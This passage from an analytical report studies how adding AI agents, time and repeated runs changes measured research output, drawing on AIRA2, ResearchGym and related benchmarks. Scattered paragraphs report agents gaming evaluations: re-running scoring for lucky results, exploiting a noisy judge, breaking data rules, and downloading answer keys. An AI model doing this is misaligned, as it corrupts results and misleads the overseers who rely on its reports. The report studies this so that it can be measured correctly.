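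The same thing happens without a cap if a small team leaves machines idle. Athanor would have been a good starting point, since jobs occupied its GPUs 93 percent of the time and GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents less than 1 percent of the time. More agents could have run few extra experiments there, so they would have had to help mainly by choosing better ones. In a half-empty cluster, new agents would also run experiments on the idle machines. A funder who owns such a cluster would find it useful to know that larger effect, but experimenters should report the GPU-hours used as well as those available.

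The third option is to **fix the number of experiments**, keep the team the same, and let the agents reason for longer before each experiment. This estimates the return to thought per experiment. Adding no workers means no new duplication, so the effect resembles that of faster workers. With the same example values, the earlier formula for speed gives an elasticity of 0.8. The true figure is probably lower, because this design rules out splitting the compute into more, smaller experiments. The extra time would be small. Doubling the reasoning would have added less than four hours per agent to the Athanor team's 104-hour campaign.

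Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) bears on how much better thinking could get out of the same experiments. It reports what five researchers from leading AI companies expected to happen if every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent pace. Most expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint. They saw gains from catching subtle bugs, stopping bad runs early and designing more informative tests, but disagreed about the size of those gains. One argued that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so better selection could bring large gains.

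Their guesses for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace. For a 900-fold increase in labor, this implies an average elasticity between 0.10 and 0.44, though the scenario increases both the number of workers and their speed.

### Can labor replace compute?

The result of a fixed-pool experiment depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and more labor can keep raising output while compute stays fixed. Below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute eventually stops progress from speeding up. At 1, the production function F is Cobb-Douglas.

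Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If firms responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably easy to swap. This method gives a σ of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

The second model measures compute by how many experiments a firm could run at the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even as computing got cheaper. The resulting estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

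Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm and year, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which changes the result from substitutes to mild complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They propose randomly varying how much labor and experiment compute research teams get, with AI agents as a cheaper stand-in for people.

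An experiment with agents would avoid part of the dispute if the models under study stay the same size, because a fixed pool of GPUs then allows a fixed number of experiments and the two ways of measuring compute agree. The table shows what each value of σ predicts for research effort, F, when labor grows and the pool does not, assuming that labor and compute start out equally important. The value of 0.83 comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which calculates that at that value even unlimited AI labor would speed up progress only about 30 times.

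| σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, first model) | 4.6 times | 330 times | none |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 0.89 (Whitfill and Wu, adjusted prices) | 2.9 times | 16 times | about 330 times |
| 0.83 (Forethought) | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu, second model) | no change | no change | no change |

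If labor and compute are substitutes, the measured labor elasticity rises as the team grows, because labor becomes the more important input. But if they are complements, the elasticity falls, so a measurement taken by going from two agents to four would overstate how much the next forty could add.

Running ten times as many agents on one pool should be enough to tell Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of σ apart. With a λ of 0.5, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.1 under the first estimate and not at all under the second. Values between the two are much harder to separate, because the speedup would be a factor of 1.67 at a σ of 0.83 and 1.78 at a σ of 1.

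## Longer runs, repeated runs and the best-of-many problem

There are two simple ways to add labor while holding the model, its effort setting and the scaffold constant. One is to let a single agent work longer. The other is to start the same agent several times from scratch and keep the best result. Neither requires agents to coordinate, and with repeated runs, researchers can calculate a curve of output against labor from a set of finished runs. But that curve can keep rising after the research has stopped making progress, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

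### Letting one agent work longer

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five tasks from prominent machine-learning papers of 2025. Each task kept the paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods, but removed the paper's own method. An agent running GPT-5 then had to invent a method that beat the baselines. It had one GPU, 12 hours and $10 in model fees, and made three separate runs at each task.

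The agent's scores rose early and levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider this consistent with the agent losing track of the state of its work as its context (the record of everything it had read and done) filled up. From then on it mostly retried, debugged and repeated similar experiments. When they gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve. Doubling the labor produced no gain, so the elasticity over that range was zero. There was still room to improve, since on four of the five tasks even the best run scored below an older method whose code the agent already had.

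If a cluttered context causes the plateau, clearing it should help, and a later experiment supports this. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) periodically wiped an agent's chat history but kept its files, which raised the average score on 11 long tasks from 0.45 to 0.55 (on a 0-to-1 scale) for the same spending on the agent's model. So how much a longer run helps depends on the scaffold as well as on how many good ideas are left.

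Longer runs can raise scores substantially when the original time limit was too short for the task. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents must write tasks of the right difficulty for another model. Raising one agent's limit from 45 to 180 minutes took its score from 0.184 to 0.541, an elasticity of 0.78. An agent can't determine the right difficulty by reasoning alone and has to run the target model on each draft, so the extra time helped largely by allowing more test runs. Like the April curve for weak-to-strong supervision, this result combines the effects of more labor and more experiment compute.

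Measuring how results change with the time limit requires separate runs at each limit, because an agent that knows its limit plans around it. The state of an eight-hour run after four hours is therefore a poor guide to what a four-hour run would deliver. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, a Claude Opus model almost never used up its time, but doubling the limit still raised its score by 7.6 points, pooled over two tasks. On a task that involved test flights, Opus made its twelfth flight after a median of 79 minutes in full-length runs and 51 minutes in half-length ones.

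### Repeating the run and keeping the best

Repeated runs are easier to analyse because they are independent. Let F(x) be the share of single runs that score x or less. The best of k runs scores x or less only if all k do, which has probability F(x)^k. The expected best-of-k score is the mean of this distribution, and it depends on the spread of the runs as well as their average. If every run scored the same, the best of k would be no better than a single run.

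Nobody knows F exactly, but finished runs give an estimate. Sort the scores of B finished runs from lowest to highest, x₁ to x_B, and imagine picking k of them at random. Run i is the best of the k if the other k−1 all come from the i−1 runs below it. Counting the ways to do this gives:

expected best-of-k = Σ xᵢ · C(i−1, k−1) / C(B, k)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Suppose five runs scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. Their average is 0.44, and the formula gives 0.58 for the best of two, 0.67 for three, 0.74 for four and 0.80 for all five. The elasticity is 0.40 from one run to two and 0.35 from two to four. Estimating all five points on the curve took only five runs, instead of the fifteen runs needed to test each team size separately.

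*Show Your Work* (2019) introduced a version of this calculation to report how results depend on the amount of tuning. That version allows the same run to be drawn more than once, which makes its estimates slightly too low. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the formula above, which is unbiased but varies more from sample to sample. The biased version came closer to the true value on average and less often picked the wrong one of two models. Both become unreliable as k approaches B, because nearly all the weight falls on the single best run. The total number of runs should therefore be several times the largest k of interest.

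Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) collected a much larger set of repeated runs in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting code scored 0.7148. The median result was 0.7412 for one run, 0.7493 for the best of three and 0.7548 for the best of ten. The elasticity of improvement over the starting code with respect to the number of runs was 0.24 from one run to three and 0.12 from three to ten.

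Each extra run adds less because very good runs are rare. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of 150 only 2.65. In the flight-delay runs, going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.024 and the 95th by 0.008, so repetition mostly protected against a bad run.

A best-of-k curve does not by itself give a labor elasticity, for two reasons. First, each repeat runs its own experiments, so compute grows along with labor, as it does when every added agent gets its own GPU. Second, the runs don't share results. This makes best-of-k a natural baseline for teams that do, and *AIRA_2* uses it that way.

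### Longer or more often?

The comparison of long runs with repeated ones goes back at least to RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. It gave agents and human experts seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering and combined the agents' repeated attempts as best-of-k under different time budgets. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with a two-hour budget but half as high with 32 hours. The ratio of AI to human scores fell eightfold while time rose sixteenfold. Measured by these scores, the experts' elasticity with respect to time exceeded the agents' by log 8 / log 16, or 0.75.

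That gap describes the agents of 2024, and newer studies examine how an agent should divide a fixed budget. Cai and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long on 13 tasks. The best short run did better on nine tasks, worse on three and equally well on one, and averaged 0.54 against 0.47 for the long run. Long runs with the same setup often got stuck at different scores. On one programming-contest problem, eight of them finished with scores between 68 and 100, apparently because each kept refining the approach it had settled on early.

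*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes the best length for a run when the outcome is either success or failure. Suppose a run of q steps succeeds with probability p(q) and costs c(q). A budget C pays for C/c(q) runs, which all fail with probability (1−p(q))^(C/c(q)). The best length is the q that maximizes −log(1−p(q)) / c(q), and any budget left after a run of that length should go to new runs. On one contest problem, the cost of a run grew almost quadratically with its length, as expected of an agent that rereads its history at every step.

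Runs can also be too short to produce anything. In *SEAR* (2026), agents develop programs that control robots, and whether splitting a budget across several runs helps depends on how long the model takes to reach its first success.

Splitting also requires a way to tell which run was best. The main time experiment in *OWE-Bench* used 1,440 runs to compare one run with two runs of half the length, and chose between the short runs by their score on a development set. The chosen run also did better on hidden test cases in 69 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. On one task the figure was only 50 to 52 percent, so choosing by development score there was little or no better than choosing at random.

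*ResearchGym* shows how much the two kinds of elasticity can differ. The agent's average score, as a share of what the withheld method achieved, was 0.39 for a single run and 0.76 for the best of three. That is an elasticity of 0.60 for repeating runs, compared with zero for extending the best ones. But single runs scored so low partly because several produced no valid result, and repetition made a valid result much more likely. Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods, so a funder who wants new methods would learn little from the 0.60.

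### How the best score rises without progress

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that are all equally good, and each evaluation adds some random error. The methods' scores will differ anyway, and the agent will report the highest. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean:

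κ(n) = (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The largest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. If 150 equally good candidates are each scored with independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will appear, on average, about 8 points better than it is.

This can produce an elasticity that would pass for an ordinary estimate of λ even when no method improves on the starting point. The apparent gain is then κ(n) times the standard deviation of the error. Trying 20 methods instead of 2 multiplies that gain by 3.3, which gives an elasticity of 0.52. Going from 10 methods to 150 gives 0.20. The standard deviation cancels out of both ratios, so a more precise test makes the false gains smaller but doesn't change their elasticity.

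Real methods differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead reflects true quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how much. Let s be the standard deviation of the methods' true quality and e the standard deviation of the error that differs from method to method. On average, the winner's score exceeds the methods' true mean by κ(n) · √(s² + e²). A fraction s² / (s² + e²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck, so half is luck when s and e are equal.

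They also tested systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one experiment that started from already good instructions and used 16 questions, the score on those questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

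Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own August 2026 results, noting that the agents' figure in their comparison with human researchers is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and is therefore biased upwards. They don't estimate the bias, but a rough limit is easy to calculate. On a benchmark of 200 test examples, about the size of each of theirs, a model that scores 80 percent has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the untrained model scored 50 percent, that is 5.7 points of headroom, and averaging over four benchmarks halves it to 2.8. Multiplying by 2.65 gives a bias of about 7.5 points. The true bias from this source is probably smaller, since the methods did differ and the evaluator tested them all on the same examples, though random variation in training would add to it.

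### Agents that try for a lucky score

An agent can also exploit the noise on purpose. After the August runs, a monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as suspected cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had re-evaluated the same model in the hope of a higher score. In most of the others, it had copied the benchmarks' format or disguised a plan that the rules forbade. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as a winning method. Deliberate gaming therefore probably inflated the August scores very little. Ordinary search matters more, because an honest attempt is as likely to benefit from a lucky error as a dishonest one.

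Agents in Arcadia Impact's blog-post task resubmitted drafts to exploit a noisy judge, and the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. If the judge's error had a standard deviation of one point, grading the same text 150 times would raise its best grade by 2.65 points. More agent-hours mean more gradings, so plotting the best grade against hours would show a positive elasticity even if the agents were doing no research.

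Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned their April test set into a validation set, one used for making choices. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random seeds, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions suppressed such behavior only when agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours. The PGR of 0.97 therefore partly reflects selection, though nobody has measured how much.

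Larger numbers of runs also make it more likely that the top-scoring run broke the rules. Ten of the 312 main runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka broke the task's rules on the use of data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. They hardly affect the median best-of-three score, which is 0.7499 with them and 0.7493 without them. But at that rate, a set of ten runs has a 28 percent chance of containing at least one run that broke the rules, and a set of 150 has a 99 percent chance. Someone has to check for compliance before choosing the winner, because choosing by score alone favours runs that broke the rules.

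### Scoring the winner again

The basic remedy is to measure the winner on data that was not used to choose it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that reporting the score used to choose the winner gives results that are consistently too high, and that adding a standard confidence interval does not correct the estimate.

**Re-scoring** means evaluating the winner again on new examples, ideally after retraining it with a new random seed. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, for about a tenth of the search's cost.

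To correct an elasticity, an experimenter has to re-score the winner at every amount of labor. In an invented example, the methods improve on the baseline by 0.10 on average, and both s and e are 0.05:

| Scores used | Gain with 10 methods | Gain with 150 methods | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners' original scores | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Both winners re-scored | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Only the final winner re-scored | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.03 |

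In the last row, a team carefully validates its final result but compares it with unvalidated scores from earlier in the run, which makes the additional labor look harmful. The correction also needs to be more precise than re-scoring on 64 questions allows. The two re-scored gains differ by 4 points, less than the typical error of 5.7 that remained after re-scoring on that many questions.

**Splitting the test data** in advance does the same thing, with one part used to choose the winner and the other to report its score. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used 100,000 flights to choose and a million to report. With so much data, choosing on the first part gave the same medians as choosing with hindsight on the second, so their best-of-k gains are real for that task. *SEAR* found a small difference on one set of robot tasks, where picking the best of three full runs beat a single run by 17 points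 with hindsight and by 15 points using validation scores.

When there is less data, splitting it makes the best method harder to find. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the highest of several estimates never underestimates the best option's true value on average, and that cross-validation, which chooses an option on one part of the data and scores it on another, never overestimates it on average. The cross-validated figure is more useful to a funder because it estimates the value of the method the agents would actually deliver. It also makes the curve flatten once the agents produce more candidates than the data can distinguish. The elasticity should include this flattening, because extra ideas are worth little if nobody can recognise the good ones.

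**A held-out test of a different kind** can also catch improvements that are real on the benchmark but don't carry over to anything else. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods for some further tests, so it served as a validation set for that purpose. Their untouched test was Petri, an automated audit in which a model invents new scenarios and scores the responses. In a test of this kind, on flights from a later year, the flight-delay programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code. Such a loss need not change the elasticity. If every program kept a third of its gain, all points on the curve would fall by the same factor and its slope on logarithmic axes would stay the same. The elasticity falls only if the programs that took more labor lose a larger share of their gain.

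These remedies correct the measurement but don't necessarily improve the research. Hu and Tang also had the system confirm each change on a second half of its questions before accepting it. Over whole runs, systems that did this ended 1.6 points below those that accepted any apparent improvement, though a difference that small could be chance.

### What the score's scale does to the elasticity

Even with no noise, the elasticity depends on where the score's zero is. The flight-delay results give three different answers for the same runs:

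| Output measured as | One run | Best of ten | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.7412 | 0.7548 | 0.008 |
| AUC above random guessing (0.5) | 0.2412 | 0.2548 | 0.024 |
| AUC above the starting code (0.7148) | 0.0264 | 0.0400 | 0.18 |

Subtracting a baseline c from a score y multiplies its elasticity by y / (y − c), which is very large when y is just above c. Scores near zero also inflate elasticity. In *AutoDataBench*, the longer time limit raised the score on one group of tasks from 0.06 to 0.44 and on another from 0.18 to 0.62. The second group gained more points, but the first has the higher elasticity, about 1.4 compared with 0.9. For research on new methods, improvement over the best existing method is usually the most sensible output, but it has to be large enough to measure.

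A ceiling on the score has the opposite effect. If the score can't exceed 1, multiplying labor by m from a starting score of y gives a measured elasticity of at most log(1/y) / log m. From a score of 0.80, ten times the labor gives at most about 0.10. From April's score of 0.97, doubling the labor gives at most about 0.04, even if the agents solve the problem completely.

One response is to measure the remaining gap between the score and 1. If doubling the labor raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95, the elasticity of the score is 0.08. The gap has halved, so the elasticity of its inverse is 1. Both figures are correct, but they can't both go into the same forecast, and an experimenter who chooses the scale after seeing the results can get almost any answer.

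The difficulty of the task also affects how much repetition helps. Cai and colleagues gave three models logic puzzles of increasing size and measured how much the results of identical runs varied. The variation was greatest when a model reached about half the performance of a strong conventional solver, and it almost disappeared when the puzzles were trivial or far too hard. Since best-of-k depends on this variation, a better model can have a lower elasticity on a task simply because the task is easy for it.

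Measuring how long agents take to reach a fixed score avoids much of this, because stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change when they reach it. For instance, the August agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. If doubling the labor cut that time to 70 percent, the work would go 1.43 times as fast, an elasticity of 0.51. The threshold has to be well below the ceiling, and the agents must reach it on fresh test data, since more attempts also make a lucky score likely sooner.

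## Adding agents that share their results

Repeated runs add labor, but the agent in one run can't use the results of another. Agents that can build on each other's programs might get more done in the same hours, or they might waste some of that time by all pursuing the same idea. The fullest data on this come from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026), which ran the same system with one, two, four and eight agents. The tasks were 30 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Each run lasted 72 hours, with three runs per contest.

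### The experiment and its fitted law

A central program, the orchestrator, keeps a collection of all finished solutions and their scores. When an agent becomes free, the orchestrator gives it one solution to improve or, 15 percent of the time, two to combine. It chooses at random but strongly favours high scores, so when the collection holds ten solutions, it picks the best one 45 percent of the time. The agent then studies the data, writes code and debugs it until it has a new solution to submit. Agents share results only through the collection and never message or wait for each other.

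Every agent has its own GPU, so the results say more about λ, the parallelization penalty, than about the labor elasticity.

The score is the solution's percentile rank, roughly the share of human competitors it would have beaten. The table gives the average score over all contests, with the predictions of a fitted formula in parentheses.

| Team | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
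| 1 agent, Gemini 3.0 | 41.3 (41.5) | 56.8 (57.4) | 63.5 (63.0) |
| 4 agents, Gemini 3.0 | 56.9 (54.7) | 71.2 (69.7) | 76.5 (74.4) |
| 8 agents, Gemini 3.0 | 59.9 (59.6) | 71.8 (73.8) | 76.0 (78.0) |
| 8 agents, Gemini 3.1 | 71.7 (62.4) | 81.5 (82.5) | 83.1 (86.9) |

The formula for the percentile P of N agents after t hours is:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), with g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

For Gemini 3.0, the best fit has α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, and it explains 98 percent of the variance. The formula reproduces the reported scores only with base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, it would give eight agents a score of 93.7 after 24 hours.

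Rearranging the first part gives g = P / (100 − P), which is the number of competitors beaten for each one still ahead. It equals 1 at the 50th percentile and 3 at the 75th. Unlike the percentile, g has no upper limit, so it is a better measure of output for calculating an elasticity.

Only the last factor of g depends on the number of agents. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to log N gives:

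elasticity of g = βN / [(βN + 1) · ln(βN + 1)]

This is 0.47 at one agent, 0.38 at two, 0.32 at four and 0.26 at eight, however long the team has been running. The elasticity of the percentile itself is this value multiplied by 1 / (g + 1), the share of competitors still ahead. After 24 hours that leaves 0.20 at one agent and 0.07 at eight. The large drop is mostly due to the ceiling effect again.

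Hambardzumyan and colleagues also built the formula so that P approaches 100 as the number of agents grows, which implies that enough agents could beat every competitor within an hour. This assumption conflicts with Trammell's argument that there is a limit on useful research effort, and the formula's good fit up to eight agents is not evidence against such a limit.

### Four agents did about as well as eight

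The data may already show some flattening that the formula doesn't capture. After 24 hours, four agents scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8. After 72 hours, the four agents scored slightly higher. The elasticity of g from four agents to eight is therefore 0.04 at 24 hours and −0.04 at 72, whereas the formula predicts 0.29 for both.

Neither figure is precise. The standard errors on the scores are about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the elasticity between four and eight agents has a standard error of around 0.35, which is too large to distinguish the formula's prediction from no gain. The comparison of one agent with eight is more informative because the teams differ by a larger factor. At 24 hours it gives an elasticity of 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.11.

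The 98 percent fit is weak evidence that the formula is right about the last doubling, because most of the variation it explains comes from scores rising over time and from the gap between one agent and several.

Measuring the time to reach a fixed score leads to a different conclusion about the same runs. One agent needed 24 hours to reach 56.8, and four agents reached 56.9 in three hours. Four times the labor and compute made the work eight times as fast, an elasticity of 1.5. That would mean no parallelization penalty between one agent and four. The penalty then appears almost all at once, since eight agents took about as long as four to pass a score of 71.

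The estimate of 1.5 is imprecise because a single agent's score is rising so slowly by 24 hours that a small error in it greatly changes the estimated time to reach 56.8. If the true score at 24 hours were one standard error higher, a curve of the fitted shape would pass 56.8 after about 13 hours. The speedup would then be a little over fourfold and the elasticity about 1.05. A true score below 56.8 would push the elasticity above 1.5. But even 1.05 is well above the usual guesses for λ, and a funder choosing between one agent and four would care more about this elasticity than about the elasticity of g.

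Hambardzumyan and colleagues use their formula to divide a fixed budget of B agent-hours between agents and time. If N · t is fixed at B, the product of βN and γt is also fixed, and g is largest when the two are equal. The best number of agents is then √(γB/β). The formula puts the best split of 192 agent-hours (eight agents running for a day) at ten agents for 19 hours. Doubling the budget calls for 1.4 times as many agents running for 1.4 times as long.

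### How much of the gain came from sharing

To test whether sharing mattered, the study also ran eight agents that wrote every solution without access to earlier ones. The system then kept the solution that scored best on data the agents had not used. The last two columns give the elasticity of g from one agent to eight.

| Time | 1 agent | 8 agents, no sharing | 8 agents, sharing | Elasticity, no sharing | Elasticity, sharing |
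|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 41.3 | 54.7 | 59.9 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 72 hours | 63.5 | 65.2 | 76.0 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The team's early lead over a single agent nearly disappeared within three days when its agents didn't share results, but most of it lasted when they did. An experimenter who measured elasticity at 72 hours would therefore call this kind of work almost insensitive to labor under the scaffold without sharing and moderately responsive under the one with it, even though the model and contests were the same.

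Sharing between agents may not explain the whole difference. In the version without sharing, the eight agents couldn't see each other's results, and each also forgot its own previous solution after submitting it. The single agent in the first column could keep improving its earlier work. A better baseline would run the single-agent system eight times and keep the best result.

The other comparison holds total GPU time constant. With 24 GPU-hours, eight agents running for three hours each scored 3.1 points higher than one agent running for 24 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the gap widened to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144, though a single agent would need to run longer than the 72 hours in their stated protocol to use that much GPU time. They attribute the advantage to variety, since several agents can develop the same solution in different directions at once, while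 a lone agent is more likely to get stuck refining one approach. The advantage is net of any losses from working in parallel, so the agents may still have duplicated some of each other's work.

Sharing also depends on scores that the agents can trust. In the full system, the orchestrator scores every solution on the same tenth of the labelled data, hides those labels from the agents, and uses another tenth to choose the final solution. When eight agents instead chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, they reached 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one agent in the full system, and 56.3 after 72 hours. By these scores, hidden evaluation added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

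Bugs were part of the problem. In one contest, an agent's code compared text labels with numbers, and the scoring function returned a perfect error of zero whatever the model predicted. A search that accepts such a score will always rank that solution first. In a team that shares results, that solution can become the starting point for everyone's next attempt.

Overfitting seems to have mattered much less. When the orchestrator chose the final solution using scores from the search, the results were almost as good as when it used the untouched data. Choosing the solution that scored best on the real test data would have added about 4 points.

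Hidden labels can't prevent an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. On a second set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual audit found problems with five of those results. For a set of financial questions, one agent downloaded the original answers and looked them up. The Kaggle contests have a milder version of this problem, because many winning solutions are public and the model may have seen them in training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply be more likely to recall one during a longer search. Some of the measured elasticity could therefore come from recall, which would help little on a problem nobody has solved.

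### An upgrade worth dozens of agents

The AIRA2 scores show how labor and capability can be confounded. On Gemini 3.0, going from one agent to eight raised the 24-hour percentile from 56.8 to 71.8, and the elasticity of g was 0.32. Suppose the lab had published only two results, an older one with one agent on Gemini 3.0 and a newer one with eight agents on Gemini 3.1. The percentile would have gone from 56.8 to 81.5, and crediting the whole gain to the added agents would have given an elasticity of 0.58. The extra 0.26 comes from the model upgrade, which raised g by 73 percent with the number of agents unchanged (log 1.73 / log 8 = 0.26).

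Matching the newer team would take an estimated 66 Gemini 3.0 agents, rather than eight. This estimate comes from setting the fitted g for 24 hours equal to the value at the 81.5th percentile and solving for N. A funder who mistook the upgrade for added labor would plan as if 58 more agents had been run.

The 66 is very uncertain. Moving the newer team's score down or up by one standard error changes the 66 to 23 or 290. It also lies far outside the range of the data. If the flattening between four and eight agents is real, no number of older agents would be enough.

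Nor is there a fixed exchange rate between new agents and old ones. The study fitted the same formula to Gemini 3.1. Equating the two fitted formulas at 24 hours gives:

βN_old + 1 = (βN_new + 1)^1.67

One new agent is then worth about four old ones, but eight new agents are worth 97 old ones. (The figure is higher than 66 because the Gemini 3.1 formula slightly overshoots the measured score.) A better model raises a team's output by the same percentage at any size, but a large team would have to grow by a much larger factor than a small one to get the same gain by adding agents. So the four-to-one ratio found by comparing the two models working alone would be wrong for a team.

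Measuring the upgrade's equivalent in hours is more reliable because it needs no extrapolation. Eight agents on Gemini 3.1 scored 71.7 after three hours, and eight on Gemini 3.0 scored 71.8 after 24 hours. At that level, upgrading the model had about the same effect as running the agents eight times as long.

The upgrade's effect is also better established than the errors on the averages suggest. Those errors include the large differences between easy and hard contests, but both teams entered the same 30. Comparing them contest by contest gives a gain of 9.8 points with a standard error of about 2.9, rather than the 4.7 from treating the two averages as independent. Eight contests account for almost nine tenths of the gain. On 13 others, the older model had already reached the 95th percentile or higher, so neither a better model nor more agents could have added much. Luck explains at least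 part of the gain in one of the eight, a contest on locating smartphones, where the newer team's results ranged from the 5th percentile to the 100th.

The same confound affects the paper's main comparison with other systems. AIRA2 scored 81.5 and the previous best system, CobraAgent, scored 72.7, but AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent used one. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used as much GPU time as CobraAgent did in a day, its score was 71.7.

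OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 combined an unreleased model with 10,000 agents, and there is no second run to compare it with. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, thinks the number of agents deserves less than a tenth of the credit. He thinks 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hasn't tried because running thousands of agents is so expensive. The split is much more even in the AIRA2 data, where 55 percent of the rise in log g between one older agent and eight newer ones came from the added agents and 45 percent from the newer model. The two cases may really differ that much, but only the AIRA2 split is based on comparison runs.

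### Does the penalty change with the model?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that β depends on the scaffold (how the system divides tasks, passes on results and selects solutions), while α and γ depend on the model. If they are right, a lab could measure the elasticity of g once with a cheap model and use the result for every later model, because that elasticity depends only on β.

They tested the idea by holding β at its Gemini 3.0 value, fitting α and γ to Gemini 3.1 runs with one and two agents, and predicting the scores of runs with eight agents. The typical error was 3.6 percentile points. The prediction looks successful at 24 hours, when the predicted score was 82.5 and the measured score was 81.5.

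But a very different β would have passed too. If β is 20 instead of 4.854, and α is adjusted so that the predictions for one and two agents change by no more than about a point, the formula gives 79.8 for eight agents, which is also well within the standard error of 3.2. The elasticity at eight agents would be 0.20 instead of 0.26. A β of 1 would raise the elasticity to 0.40 and the prediction to 86.8, which is harder to reconcile with the data but not impossible.

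The prediction is also wrong about how scores change over time. In the prediction, g quadruples between 3 and 72 hours, but the measured value only about doubled. As a result, the prediction is 9 points too low at 3 hours and 4 points too high at 72. The test is compatible with a constant β but isn't good evidence for one, because it used one held-out team size and two successive versions of the same model.

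β may change for some newer models because developers have started training them to work in teams. According to Understanding AI, Brown says that OpenAI now trains its models in some environments that contain other agents, gives them tools to send messages, and encourages them to pursue objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. If two models are equally good alone but only one has had this training, that one should lose less when it works in a large team, so the penalty would depend partly on the model.

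One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes a related change of mind, from expecting that people would need to organize agent teams carefully, much as they design companies, to thinking that models can learn to organize the work themselves. The more of this a model does, the harder it is to distinguish the scaffold from the model.

AIRA2 would be poorly suited to detecting this effect. Its agents can't message one another or divide up a problem, because the orchestrator decides what each of them works on. A model that excels at teamwork would have almost no opportunity to use that skill. β could therefore stay constant in AIRA2 while the penalty falls from one model to the next in systems where agents organize themselves.

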